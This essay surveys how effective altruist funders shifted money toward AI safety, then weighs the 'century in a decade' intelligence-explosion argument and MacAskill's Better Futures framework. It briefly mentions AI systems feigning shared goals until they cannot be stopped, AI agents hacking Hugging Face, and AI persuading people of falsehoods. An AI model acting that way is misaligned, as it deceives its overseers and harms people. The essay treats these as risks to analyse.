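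The exits seem to reflect Moskovitz's lack of conviction in some areas rather than a shift of money toward AI. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on digital minds, an AI subject, as an example of a new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Moskovitz explained that he spent energy on nearly every area he funded, and that this was hard to justify where he lacked conviction. After thinking about insects for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that they should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider work on digital minds.

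### The growth of the AI program

Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this pace was too slow. It had struggled to make senior hires and had been disappointed by earlier grants. He also thought it had been slow to see that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

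Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, more than tripled its technical safety giving that year, from $46 million to $157 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger had once doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues believed, but he now thought people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. In March 2026 he warned that total AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September, Coefficient expected it to nearly triple, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

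| Coefficient's giving, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | On track for over 1,000 |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 87 | – | 1,000 allocated |
| All giving | Roughly 670 | Over 1,000 | On track for 2,000 |

The first three rows for 2026 already add up to more than the total, which comes from a September news report. The total may have been too low. It may also count money paid out, while the AI figure counts grants in full when Coefficient promises them, including those that run for two or three years.

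Coefficient's first reason for the increase was shorter timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants had shortened her own, citing AI coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies, though she thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long. Its second reason was that it expected other donors to arrive soon. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years.

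Coefficient also changed its grantmaking so that a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is starting an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. One Coefficient team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others spread their work across different possible arrival dates.

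Growth on this scale weakens one of the original arguments for working on AI, that the field was neglected. Wiblin's scores for 80,000 Hours assumed that the field received $10 million a year. Coefficient alone now commits about a hundred times that, which would lower AI's neglectedness score by four points. If nothing else had changed, AI's lead over health in developing countries would shrink from a factor of over a thousand to a factor of over ten. AI would still rank first, but the uncertainty in the scores could easily erase that lead. Berger, however, thinks safety research has also become more tractable.

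### Did global health and animals lose money?

Coefficient appears to have given more to causes other than AI and biosecurity in 2025 than in 2024, although their share of its giving fell. Its total giving grew by over 50 percent in 2025 to over $1 billion, which puts 2024 at roughly $670 million. That is below the $750 million Open Philanthropy reported for 2023, though the two totals may not be counted the same way. On these rough figures, the other causes received about $470 million in 2024, or about 70 percent of the total, and about $580 million in 2025, or under 60 percent.

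This remainder also includes science, housing and possibly some AI policy, so it doesn't show that health and animal welfare each gained funding. Open Philanthropy's funding for GiveWell's recommended charities fell in absolute terms for a while. Its malaria and vitamin A grants totaled $129 million in 2023, while all its grants to those charities totaled $87 million in 2024.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, more than 11 times the 2024 figure. Its AI giving grew about sixfold over the same period. Coefficient gave nearly twice as much to AI as to GiveWell's charities in 2024, and about the same amount to each in 2026. Its largest single grant, announced in August, was for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with Coefficient contributing $212 million of the $276 million total.

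Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future donations as the main reason for the increase. If other donors will pay for much of the work in later years, a funder with cash does more good by spending it now, while the cheapest ways of saving lives are still unfunded. Trammell's impatient funders behave similarly. Coefficient also lowered its standard for health grants, reversing the increase it made after its assets fell in 2022. It now accepts a cost of about $100 for a year of healthy life, up from $50.

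Transformative AI was a secondary reason for Coefficient to spend its global health money sooner. Coefficient expects that a safe transition could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for aid. Shorter timelines thus led the funder to spend faster on both AI safety and malaria.

Coefficient calls the $1 billion a "one-off surge." If the allocation to GiveWell's charities went back to $175 million next year and AI giving stayed at $1 billion, AI would receive almost six times as much. Forum users disagreed about whether the surge would take money from other causes. One participant in the discussion on *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* became much less opposed to it after learning that it mostly wouldn't.

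Changes in animal welfare funding are harder to trace. Coefficient says it is significantly increasing its farm animal giving in 2026 but gives no annual totals, and a commenter in the same discussion notes that its website now shows only selected grants. The 2024 exits are the clearest documented cut. Farm animal giving may well have grown in dollars while its share fell, but the published figures can't confirm either.

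A shrinking share of funding can affect a cause even when the dollar amount doesn't fall. In 2025, Open Philanthropy staff who make grants for fundraising and careers work in global health wrote that EA's growing focus on catastrophic risks was making things harder for such groups. Talent programs in particular struggle to find funders outside EA, so they depend more than most on the movement's priorities.

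### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) let ordinary donors pool money for longtermist projects, many of them small grants to individuals. It started in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, which CEA runs. Its managers closed it in August 2026. One of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, noting that the others might not agree with every point.

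In 2017 few funders besides the LTFF made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several had large programs for technical research, career changes and policy. The manager thought AI safety needed people who notice important ideas that others overlook and act on them quickly. He considered this a greater need than more hours of grant evaluation, which people often say the field needs to handle the money that is coming. Full-time grantmakers are badly placed to find and act on such ideas, he argued, because they spend little time on technical work or on building organizations. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did other jobs, but those jobs now limited the time they could give the fund. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons.

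The grants that most excited the manager also caused friction with CEA. They were often unusual, such as grants to individuals or for-profit companies, or for work close to policy. They took a great deal of time and created legal and reputational risks for CEA, and he changed what he would consider to avoid these problems. He thought CEA was making a reasonable tradeoff, but he didn't want to make it himself.

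About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, to be spent mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so goes to start the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads within EA Funds. The managers didn't pass on the LTFF name because they thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgment of particular people, and the new team should build its own.

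The new Transformative AI Fund supports early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI or address other implications of transformative AI. The LTFF could fund anything that improved the long-term future, including pandemic prevention, but most of its grants in recent years had concerned AI, so the practical change is smaller than the formal one. Still, people who gave to the LTFF for other reasons have partly paid for a fund that would reject the projects they had in mind. The new fund keeps the LTFF's open application process, so people with an early idea and no connections can still apply at any time.

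The sums are tiny next to those of Coefficient, which committed $352 million to AI safety and related work in August alone. The closure mainly removed a source of independent decisions.

### How Lightcone Commons divides money

*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's announcement of the platform, describes how it lets donors share the work of choosing projects and the cost of funding them. The platform builds on software that had already been used to distribute over $100 million, much of it from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

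Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much money each should get before the next one becomes a better use of funds. A funder does the same with evaluators. For example, a funder might follow Alice's list for the first $1 million and then divide further money between Alice's and Bob's lists. Funders can also choose projects directly.

When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the first has $6 million and would give the project up to $100,000, and the second has $2 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. This removes the temptation to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay.

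Habryka expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due by October 22, 2026, and a new round about every three months. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among the largest funders, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, were each contributing about $2 million. No funder can block another's grant, and applicants don't have to be charities. The funders choose what to support, but Habryka expected most of the money to go toward AI.

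Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting funders, who may not be able to tell good judgment from confident writing. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worries that evaluators' judgment could also be damaged because people who want money have a reason to influence what evaluators hear. This hasn't happened to him so far, which he credits partly to the fund's success in shutting out applicants who try to game the process.

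### Donations from AI company employees

Many funders are now planning for gifts from people who own shares in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners spent 10 percent of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, compares this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American giving.

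The documented sums are far smaller. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, but doesn't say how much came from AI company employees. Future amounts are hard to predict because, according to Coefficient's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the money for global health and wellbeing depends on what the shares are worth, how much of that value people give away soon, and how much of the giving goes to those causes. If each were half of what Coefficient expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount. Coefficient thinks the money is as likely to be much more than expected as to be low or zero.

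Using AI wealth to fund work on AI also creates a conflict of interest. Donors who own shares in a company could fund both the researchers who test its models and the policy groups that propose rules for it. Those groups might hesitate to recommend a long pause in development, or anything else that would sharply reduce the donors' wealth, even without pressure from donors. Competition between the companies makes this worse. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyze the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. If Anthropic's staff become major donors to Coefficient, OpenAI could reasonably question the independence of such a review. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and Good Ventures still provides most of its money.

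In October, Coefficient Giving announced that any equity it obtains by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. The rule keeps Coefficient from profiting from the companies it supports, but it does not cover shares its donors own. Lightcone Commons had similarly waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but a commenter on the LTFF's closure was more worried about bias in who gets funded, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

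Berger argues that philanthropic funding is better than the alternatives, since companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves and government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. That is a good argument for accepting the money, but a weaker one for letting a few shareholders supply most of it. Donors could reduce the problem by giving through funds whose evaluators they don't choose, or to causes such as malaria, where their shares create no conflict of interest.

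The expected gifts also bring back a risk from the FTX years, that organizations will expand to use donations that may never come. Coefficient's current grants are much safer than the Future Fund's promises were, because Good Ventures already has the money. But Coefficient is also encouraging grantees to expand to prepare for the new gifts. If AI shares fall before their owners give, organizations that hired in 2026 may have to shrink in 2027 or 2028, and the losses would affect global health charities as well as AI safety groups.

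## Why might AI compress a century of change into a decade?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that people need to start on some of the resulting problems before such AI exists. They disagree with the many people who expect superintelligent AI and think that keeping it safe and under control is enough. Those people believe that if AI escapes human control, nothing else will matter, and that if it stays under control, it will solve humanity's other problems. The growth in AI funding has mostly paid for work on safety and control.

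Forethought published its paper in March 2025. On its home page, *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Forethought describes itself as a small research nonprofit concerned with the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its researchers study how AI and technology might develop, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, which uses of AI would help most with other problems, and what a great future after AGI would look like. Forethought expects that AI may soon match human scientists and asks what to do about it, whereas the Global Priorities Institute asked how to compare the world's problems.

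MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The United Nations, the World Bank and NATO would all form within eight months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in those negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't, as if everyone lived through a normal century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

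### How fast research effort could grow

The argument begins with the pace of AI progress in early 2025. The computing power companies used for their largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends made training more than ten times as effective every year.

Companies can use that gain to build smarter models or to run more copies of the same model for the same money. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about four cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The supply of chips for running models, known as inference compute, grew about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates suggests that the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year.

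MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They describe it as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because it grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, since human research effort doubles about every 18 years and AI research effort about every 11 weeks.

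Fast growth in AI research effort makes little difference while AI does very little of the world's research. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, growing 25-fold a year would bring it to more than half the human total in two years. Once AI matches human research effort, the total grows almost as fast as AI's share of the work does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this parity within two decades and perhaps well within one. They cite a test of PhD-level science questions on which models went from barely better than guessing to beating experts in 18 months. They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure other parts of real research, such as choosing questions, working with other teams and waiting days for results.

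### The decade after parity

They then consider two scenarios for the ten years after parity:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2 times a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year, or 10 million-fold in total | 25 times a year, or 100 trillion-fold in total |

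In the conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off a self-reinforcing cycle of better software. Total computing power still grows, because companies acquire a thousand times as much for running models. One passage in the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but growth of five times a year comes to about ten million-fold over a decade, as the table shows.

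To estimate how much research a century of progress takes, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = constant × (researchers)^0.75 × (level of technology)^(−2.4)

Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work. When the level of technology doubles, the same researchers make progress less than a fifth as fast, because they have already found the easier ideas. The number of researchers has historically grown about 4 percent a year, which in this model produces technological progress of 1.25 percent a year.

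Making progress ten times faster would immediately require about 21.5 times as much research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort would then have to grow 40 percent a year, or another 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort would grow ten-million-fold, with a 10,000-fold increase from more efficient algorithms and a thousandfold increase from extra computing power for running AI. On this model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress. Because the margin is so large, the argument doesn't depend on AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate.

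A century of technology would also change industry. Machines have always needed people to operate, repair and build them, so a shortage of labor eventually limits how much more machines can produce. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all of that labor, factories could produce the robots and power plants for more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion, and think output could double every few years or even months. Energy is plentiful, since people now use the equivalent of only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The explosion would probably start slowly, because people would have to build the first capable robots. Most of the challenges they discuss could arise even without an industrial explosion.

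### Could AI research outrun experiments?

Research needs laboratories, equipment and time as well as thought. More thinking can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by assuming that physical inputs provide about 30 percent of research effort. If those inputs didn't grow at all, the calculation above would require about 7,400 times as much cognitive effort. They allow for 10,000 times as much, which is still only a thousandth of what the conservative scenario provides.

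They also argue that total progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. But this average is little help in deciding what to fund, because a century of mathematics in a decade would do little for someone waiting for a malaria vaccine. The effect on the whole economy is also uncertain, because a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as agriculture did.

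Their reply to the objection about scarce equipment is better. With enough AI labor, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments and analyzing the results. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, to have robots run them.

The choice of model matters more than any of these replies. The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are billions of them. But research that can be done in parallel might run out, leaving some researchers to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. Trammell suggested a model in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in researchers raises the rate of progress from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, not much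 above the 15 percent that a tenfold speed-up requires.

That rate also applies only at the end of the decade. If research effort grows steadily, the average rate is about 10.6 percent, or about 70 years of progress in ten. Trammell's model doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would reduce the figure further. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is less clear under these assumptions. Even 40 years of progress in a decade would strain governments, though, so the case for preparing is more robust than the estimate of a full century.

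### AI that improves itself

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions the stronger claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim depends on growth assumptions without enough support, and that its leading philosophical defenses fail.

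The dispute over growth is about whether improvements keep getting easier to make. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next one, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement. Progress speeds up briefly, then slows. Better tools often help their makers without causing runaway growth. Photocopiers must have saved time for the people who designed later models, but this did not lead to explosive improvement.

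MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI software would behave differently, based on estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubles the efficiency of software. In another paper published by Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider two further obstacles. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They find possible ways around both but don't show that AI companies could use them.

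In a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad argues for working on present problems, including poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism, rather than speculative scenarios about the far future. His objection to self-improvement doesn't apply to the conservative scenario, which relies on an enormous quantity of AI labor instead. But that scenario still assumes that algorithms can keep improving by a factor of 2.5 each year for a decade after training runs stop growing.

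*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence against that assumption. A study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones, by a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useful only to a company with enough computing power to exploit it, and progress would eventually stop if training runs stopped growing. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones.

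If algorithms stopped improving, the conservative scenario would have only a thousandfold increase in computing power for running AI. That is more than the 620-fold increase the simple model requires, but well short of the 10,000-fold increase needed once physical constraints are included. The scenario is therefore less conservative than its name suggests.

### How much AI helps AI research in 2026

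Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI progress could already be sustaining its own acceleration. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their condition is:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research spending have each tripled every year. Epoch's data suggest that multiplying effective training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. For the product of the return to research, these 6.5 points and the productivity gain per point to exceed 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

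Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9 percent per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

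The answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that AI algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and Anthropic's figure would exceed it. Research inputs may also have grown faster, however. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, which would push the threshold back up.

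A self-sustaining acceleration might not last. AI may improve one part of the training process until a different part becomes the bottleneck. And if a piece of code already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, an AI programmer can at most double its speed.

AI's research abilities are also uneven. Models generally beat people on optimization problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they have low pass rates on complex debugging. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A century of progress in those fields alone would be disruptive, but it would bring fewer new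 weapons and factories than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

In November, seven weeks after this calculation, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at very roughly twice its historical rate. This makes a strong effect of AI on research more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the effect sustains itself, since a one-time jump in productivity could also double the rate of progress.

More recent work connected with Forethought covers money as well as software. In April 2026, Davidson and three economists published a more general theory in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This cycle adds to the one in software, so AI progress could accelerate even if neither cycle were strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues left the revenue cycle out of their calculation because it works more slowly and would require estimates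 of five more quantities. It also needs electricity and building permits, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

I think the evidence supports preparing for much faster technological change, but not treating a century in a decade as the default outcome. The probability of that much change depends on whether AI can match human researchers, whether algorithms keep improving without ever-larger training runs, and whether experiments hold back most fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that nobody agrees to slow AI development.

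### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that would significantly affect the value of present and future life, depending on how people handle them. Some are dangers and others are opportunities that people could miss.

| Grand challenge | An example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems pretend to share human goals until people can no longer stop them |
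| Destructive technologies | Enough insect-sized armed drones to target everyone on Earth fit inside one large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with a robot army no longer needs the loyalty of soldiers |
| Lock-in of values | A regime builds its beliefs into AI systems that never change their minds |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they can suffer |
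| Space governance | The first country to mine asteroids turns a brief technological lead into a permanent one |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety grow faster, and others copy them |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or makes them too suspicious to accept good arguments |
| Abundance | Enormous wealth goes to a few people instead of being widely shared |

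"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a category for challenges nobody has thought of yet. A well-informed person in 1925 could not have predicted most of the problems of the next century. This unpredictability is a reason to improve decision-making in general, since detailed plans for particular technologies may turn out to be useless.

Solving one challenge can also make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would give whoever ran it a great deal of power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power, but could also rule out some ways of testing and correcting them. A funder who considers only AI takeover could therefore support a policy that makes a human takeover more likely.

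### Why people can't leave everything to better AI

If superintelligent AI could solve these problems in an afternoon, working on them now would waste money. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as finding new drugs. Nanotechnology and ways to reshape human preferences will probably come late enough that only a few experts need to prepare for them now.

Other problems may arrive before AI can help with them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence developed later. It would be too late to use that AI to restore democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

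Some opportunities also disappear before better AI arrives. The United States and China could agree now that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has little reason to sign. Similarly, within a country, nearly everyone can support limits on power until it becomes clear who would have to give some up.

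Even very capable AI can't remove every delay. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and politicians and chief executives often stay in their jobs for years. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives may therefore have been chosen long before. They will also need to understand enough about AI to use its advice. Governments could prepare now by changing the rules that prevent civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models.

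The argument is less convincing when it relies on laws and norms lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important agreements about space by around 2027, and observe that the last major one remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But technology changed at an ordinary pace during those years. If a century of change happens in ten years, a country with a large lead in space might ignore an agreement signed before it gained that lead. Early agreements are more likely to last if they include some means of enforcement or leave several countries strong enough to object.

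People can also influence what kind of help AI provides. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters a president or challenges a bad plan, and whether it helps with an illegal attempt to hold on to power. Companies and governments can decide whether only a few leaders have access to the best advice. Millions of people might come to rely on the same few models, so a small improvement in how those models behave could help with many challenges at once.

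MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation would waste little if the intelligence explosion never happens. That gives governments a good reason to prepare. A researcher who could work on either AI safety or space law has a harder choice, because time spent on one can't be spent on the other. They need to know whether the opportunity in space law will close before AI can do the work, and whether anyone else is likely to take it up first.

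## Which new causes does the AI transition create?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges describe what could go wrong, but a researcher deciding whether to leave AI safety for space law also needs to know what work there is to do. Lukas Finnveden had begun listing such work more than a year before their paper, in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (2024). He collected projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrived within about ten years and that didn't mainly concern controlling AI or aligning it with human intentions.

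The full series, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), has four parts. On governance, Finnveden wanted someone to propose norms for how countries and AI companies should behave when an intelligence explosion is possible. On epistemics, meaning how people arrive at well-founded beliefs, he suggested an organization that uses AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful kinds of AI persuasion. On digital minds, he wanted someone to turn existing ideas about what AI companies could do into plans detailed enough to carry out. The remaining part is mostly about preparing for the possibility that people can't align AI and it gains power anyway. Some misaligned AIs would still be better than others, so he suggested studying which traits of an AI's personality are easy to influence.

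Some of this work could backfire. One governance project in Forethought's *Project Ideas* is to investigate whether explosive growth is likely and risky, and to publish the case. Finnveden warns that a persuasive case might encourage people to race toward such growth. He wrote fairly little about how important his projects were compared with alignment, a comparison MacAskill took up the following year.

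### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates two ways of improving the long-term future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as through extinction or an AI takeover. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if humanity avoided such a loss, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach. Multiplying the two gives roughly the expected value of the future. He and Taylor later used the same kind of product to compare AI in 2027 with AI in 2035.

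If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving civilization would achieve 10 percent of what it could, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the share achieved from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk. MacAskill says the 80 and 10 percent figures are close to his own views.

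The comparison changes enormously with the inputs. The supplement to the whole series, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a range that he considers reasonable:

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% (the example above) | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
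| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

His ratios are correct, but for the 99 percent case, one line of the supplement mislabels the gains from solving each problem completely as the gains from reducing each by 1 percent. MacAskill settles on a ratio of about 100. Taylor's estimate that the future would be worth 0.27 after a transition in 2035, combined with an 80 percent chance of survival, gives a ratio of only about 11.

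The argument depends on the claim that a civilization that survives should still expect to fall far short of its potential. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a future can go wrong in many separate ways, such as how it treats digital beings or who gets the resources of space, and that its value is more like the product of these factors than their sum. For example, twenty factors that each reach 90 percent multiply to only about 12 percent.

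*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes this model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. The model multiplies factors between zero and one, so it can't produce a negative value, yet a civilization could fill the galaxy with suffering. MacAskill assumes that the expected value of survival is positive, and he concedes that on some moral views preventing a catastrophe could turn out to be bad. The critique also argues that, if the model is right, MacAskill understates his conclusion. A hundred factors at 63 percent each would leave about 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value, and then even very intractable work on quality would beat work on survival. That result is better evidence that the model is fragile than that everyone should stop working to prevent extinction.

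MacAskill has another argument, which needs fewer factors. People who prevent a catastrophe have probably done so in a badly run world, which is less likely to use its future well. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. Of every 20 catastrophes that people could prevent, 19 would be in the badly run world. A future that someone has saved is therefore worth only 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of the 10 percent simple average of the two worlds.

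### Is quality as easy to change as survival?

MacAskill names tractability as the strongest objection to his view. Most people don't want to die, and at the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, Americans should be willing to pay over $3 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them. Better information about the danger could therefore prompt a lot of effort to prevent it. Few people care as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use. This makes work on the latter neglected but also hard, because advocates would have to persuade people to care as well as inform them.

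The remedies also differ. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a single company can invest in alignment research, but rules about AI rights or space usually need governments to agree. Some of these questions will also arise only well into an intelligence explosion, when AI could do much of the work on them and early proposals may no longer fit. For reasons like these, *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* mostly sets aside digital sentience, AI-enabled coups and moral error. Its author sees "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI arrives.

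MacAskill's best reply is that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organizations then made it tractable. He thinks people can begin with present-day versions of later problems, as safety researchers did. Rules for mining asteroids could set precedents for other star systems, and choices about the values of current models could guide choices about superintelligence.

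AI safety is an encouraging precedent, but it is one success, and MacAskill chose it knowing how it turned out. The field benefited from the arrival of systems that researchers could run experiments on, while people studying the ownership of galaxies may have no such systems until it is too late. AI safety also took years to develop, and MacAskill accepts that the comparison looks worse for the new areas if AGI arrives in less than about three years.

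His scores favor flourishing more strongly than his conclusion does. He puts flourishing at about 100 times the scale of survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these scores make flourishing 10 to 1,000 times the higher priority. But he concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark," and says he isn't confident that flourishing is the higher priority. To make them equal, work on flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable, and he argues elsewhere in the supplement that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. Still, his caution seems wiser than relying on the multiplication, since all three scores are guesses and changing the one he trusts least could change the answer.

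### From five causes to sixteen

By the end of the series, MacAskill had six priorities besides preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists them as preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, choosing the character of AI, developing a system of AI rights, and improving AI for reasoning and coordination.

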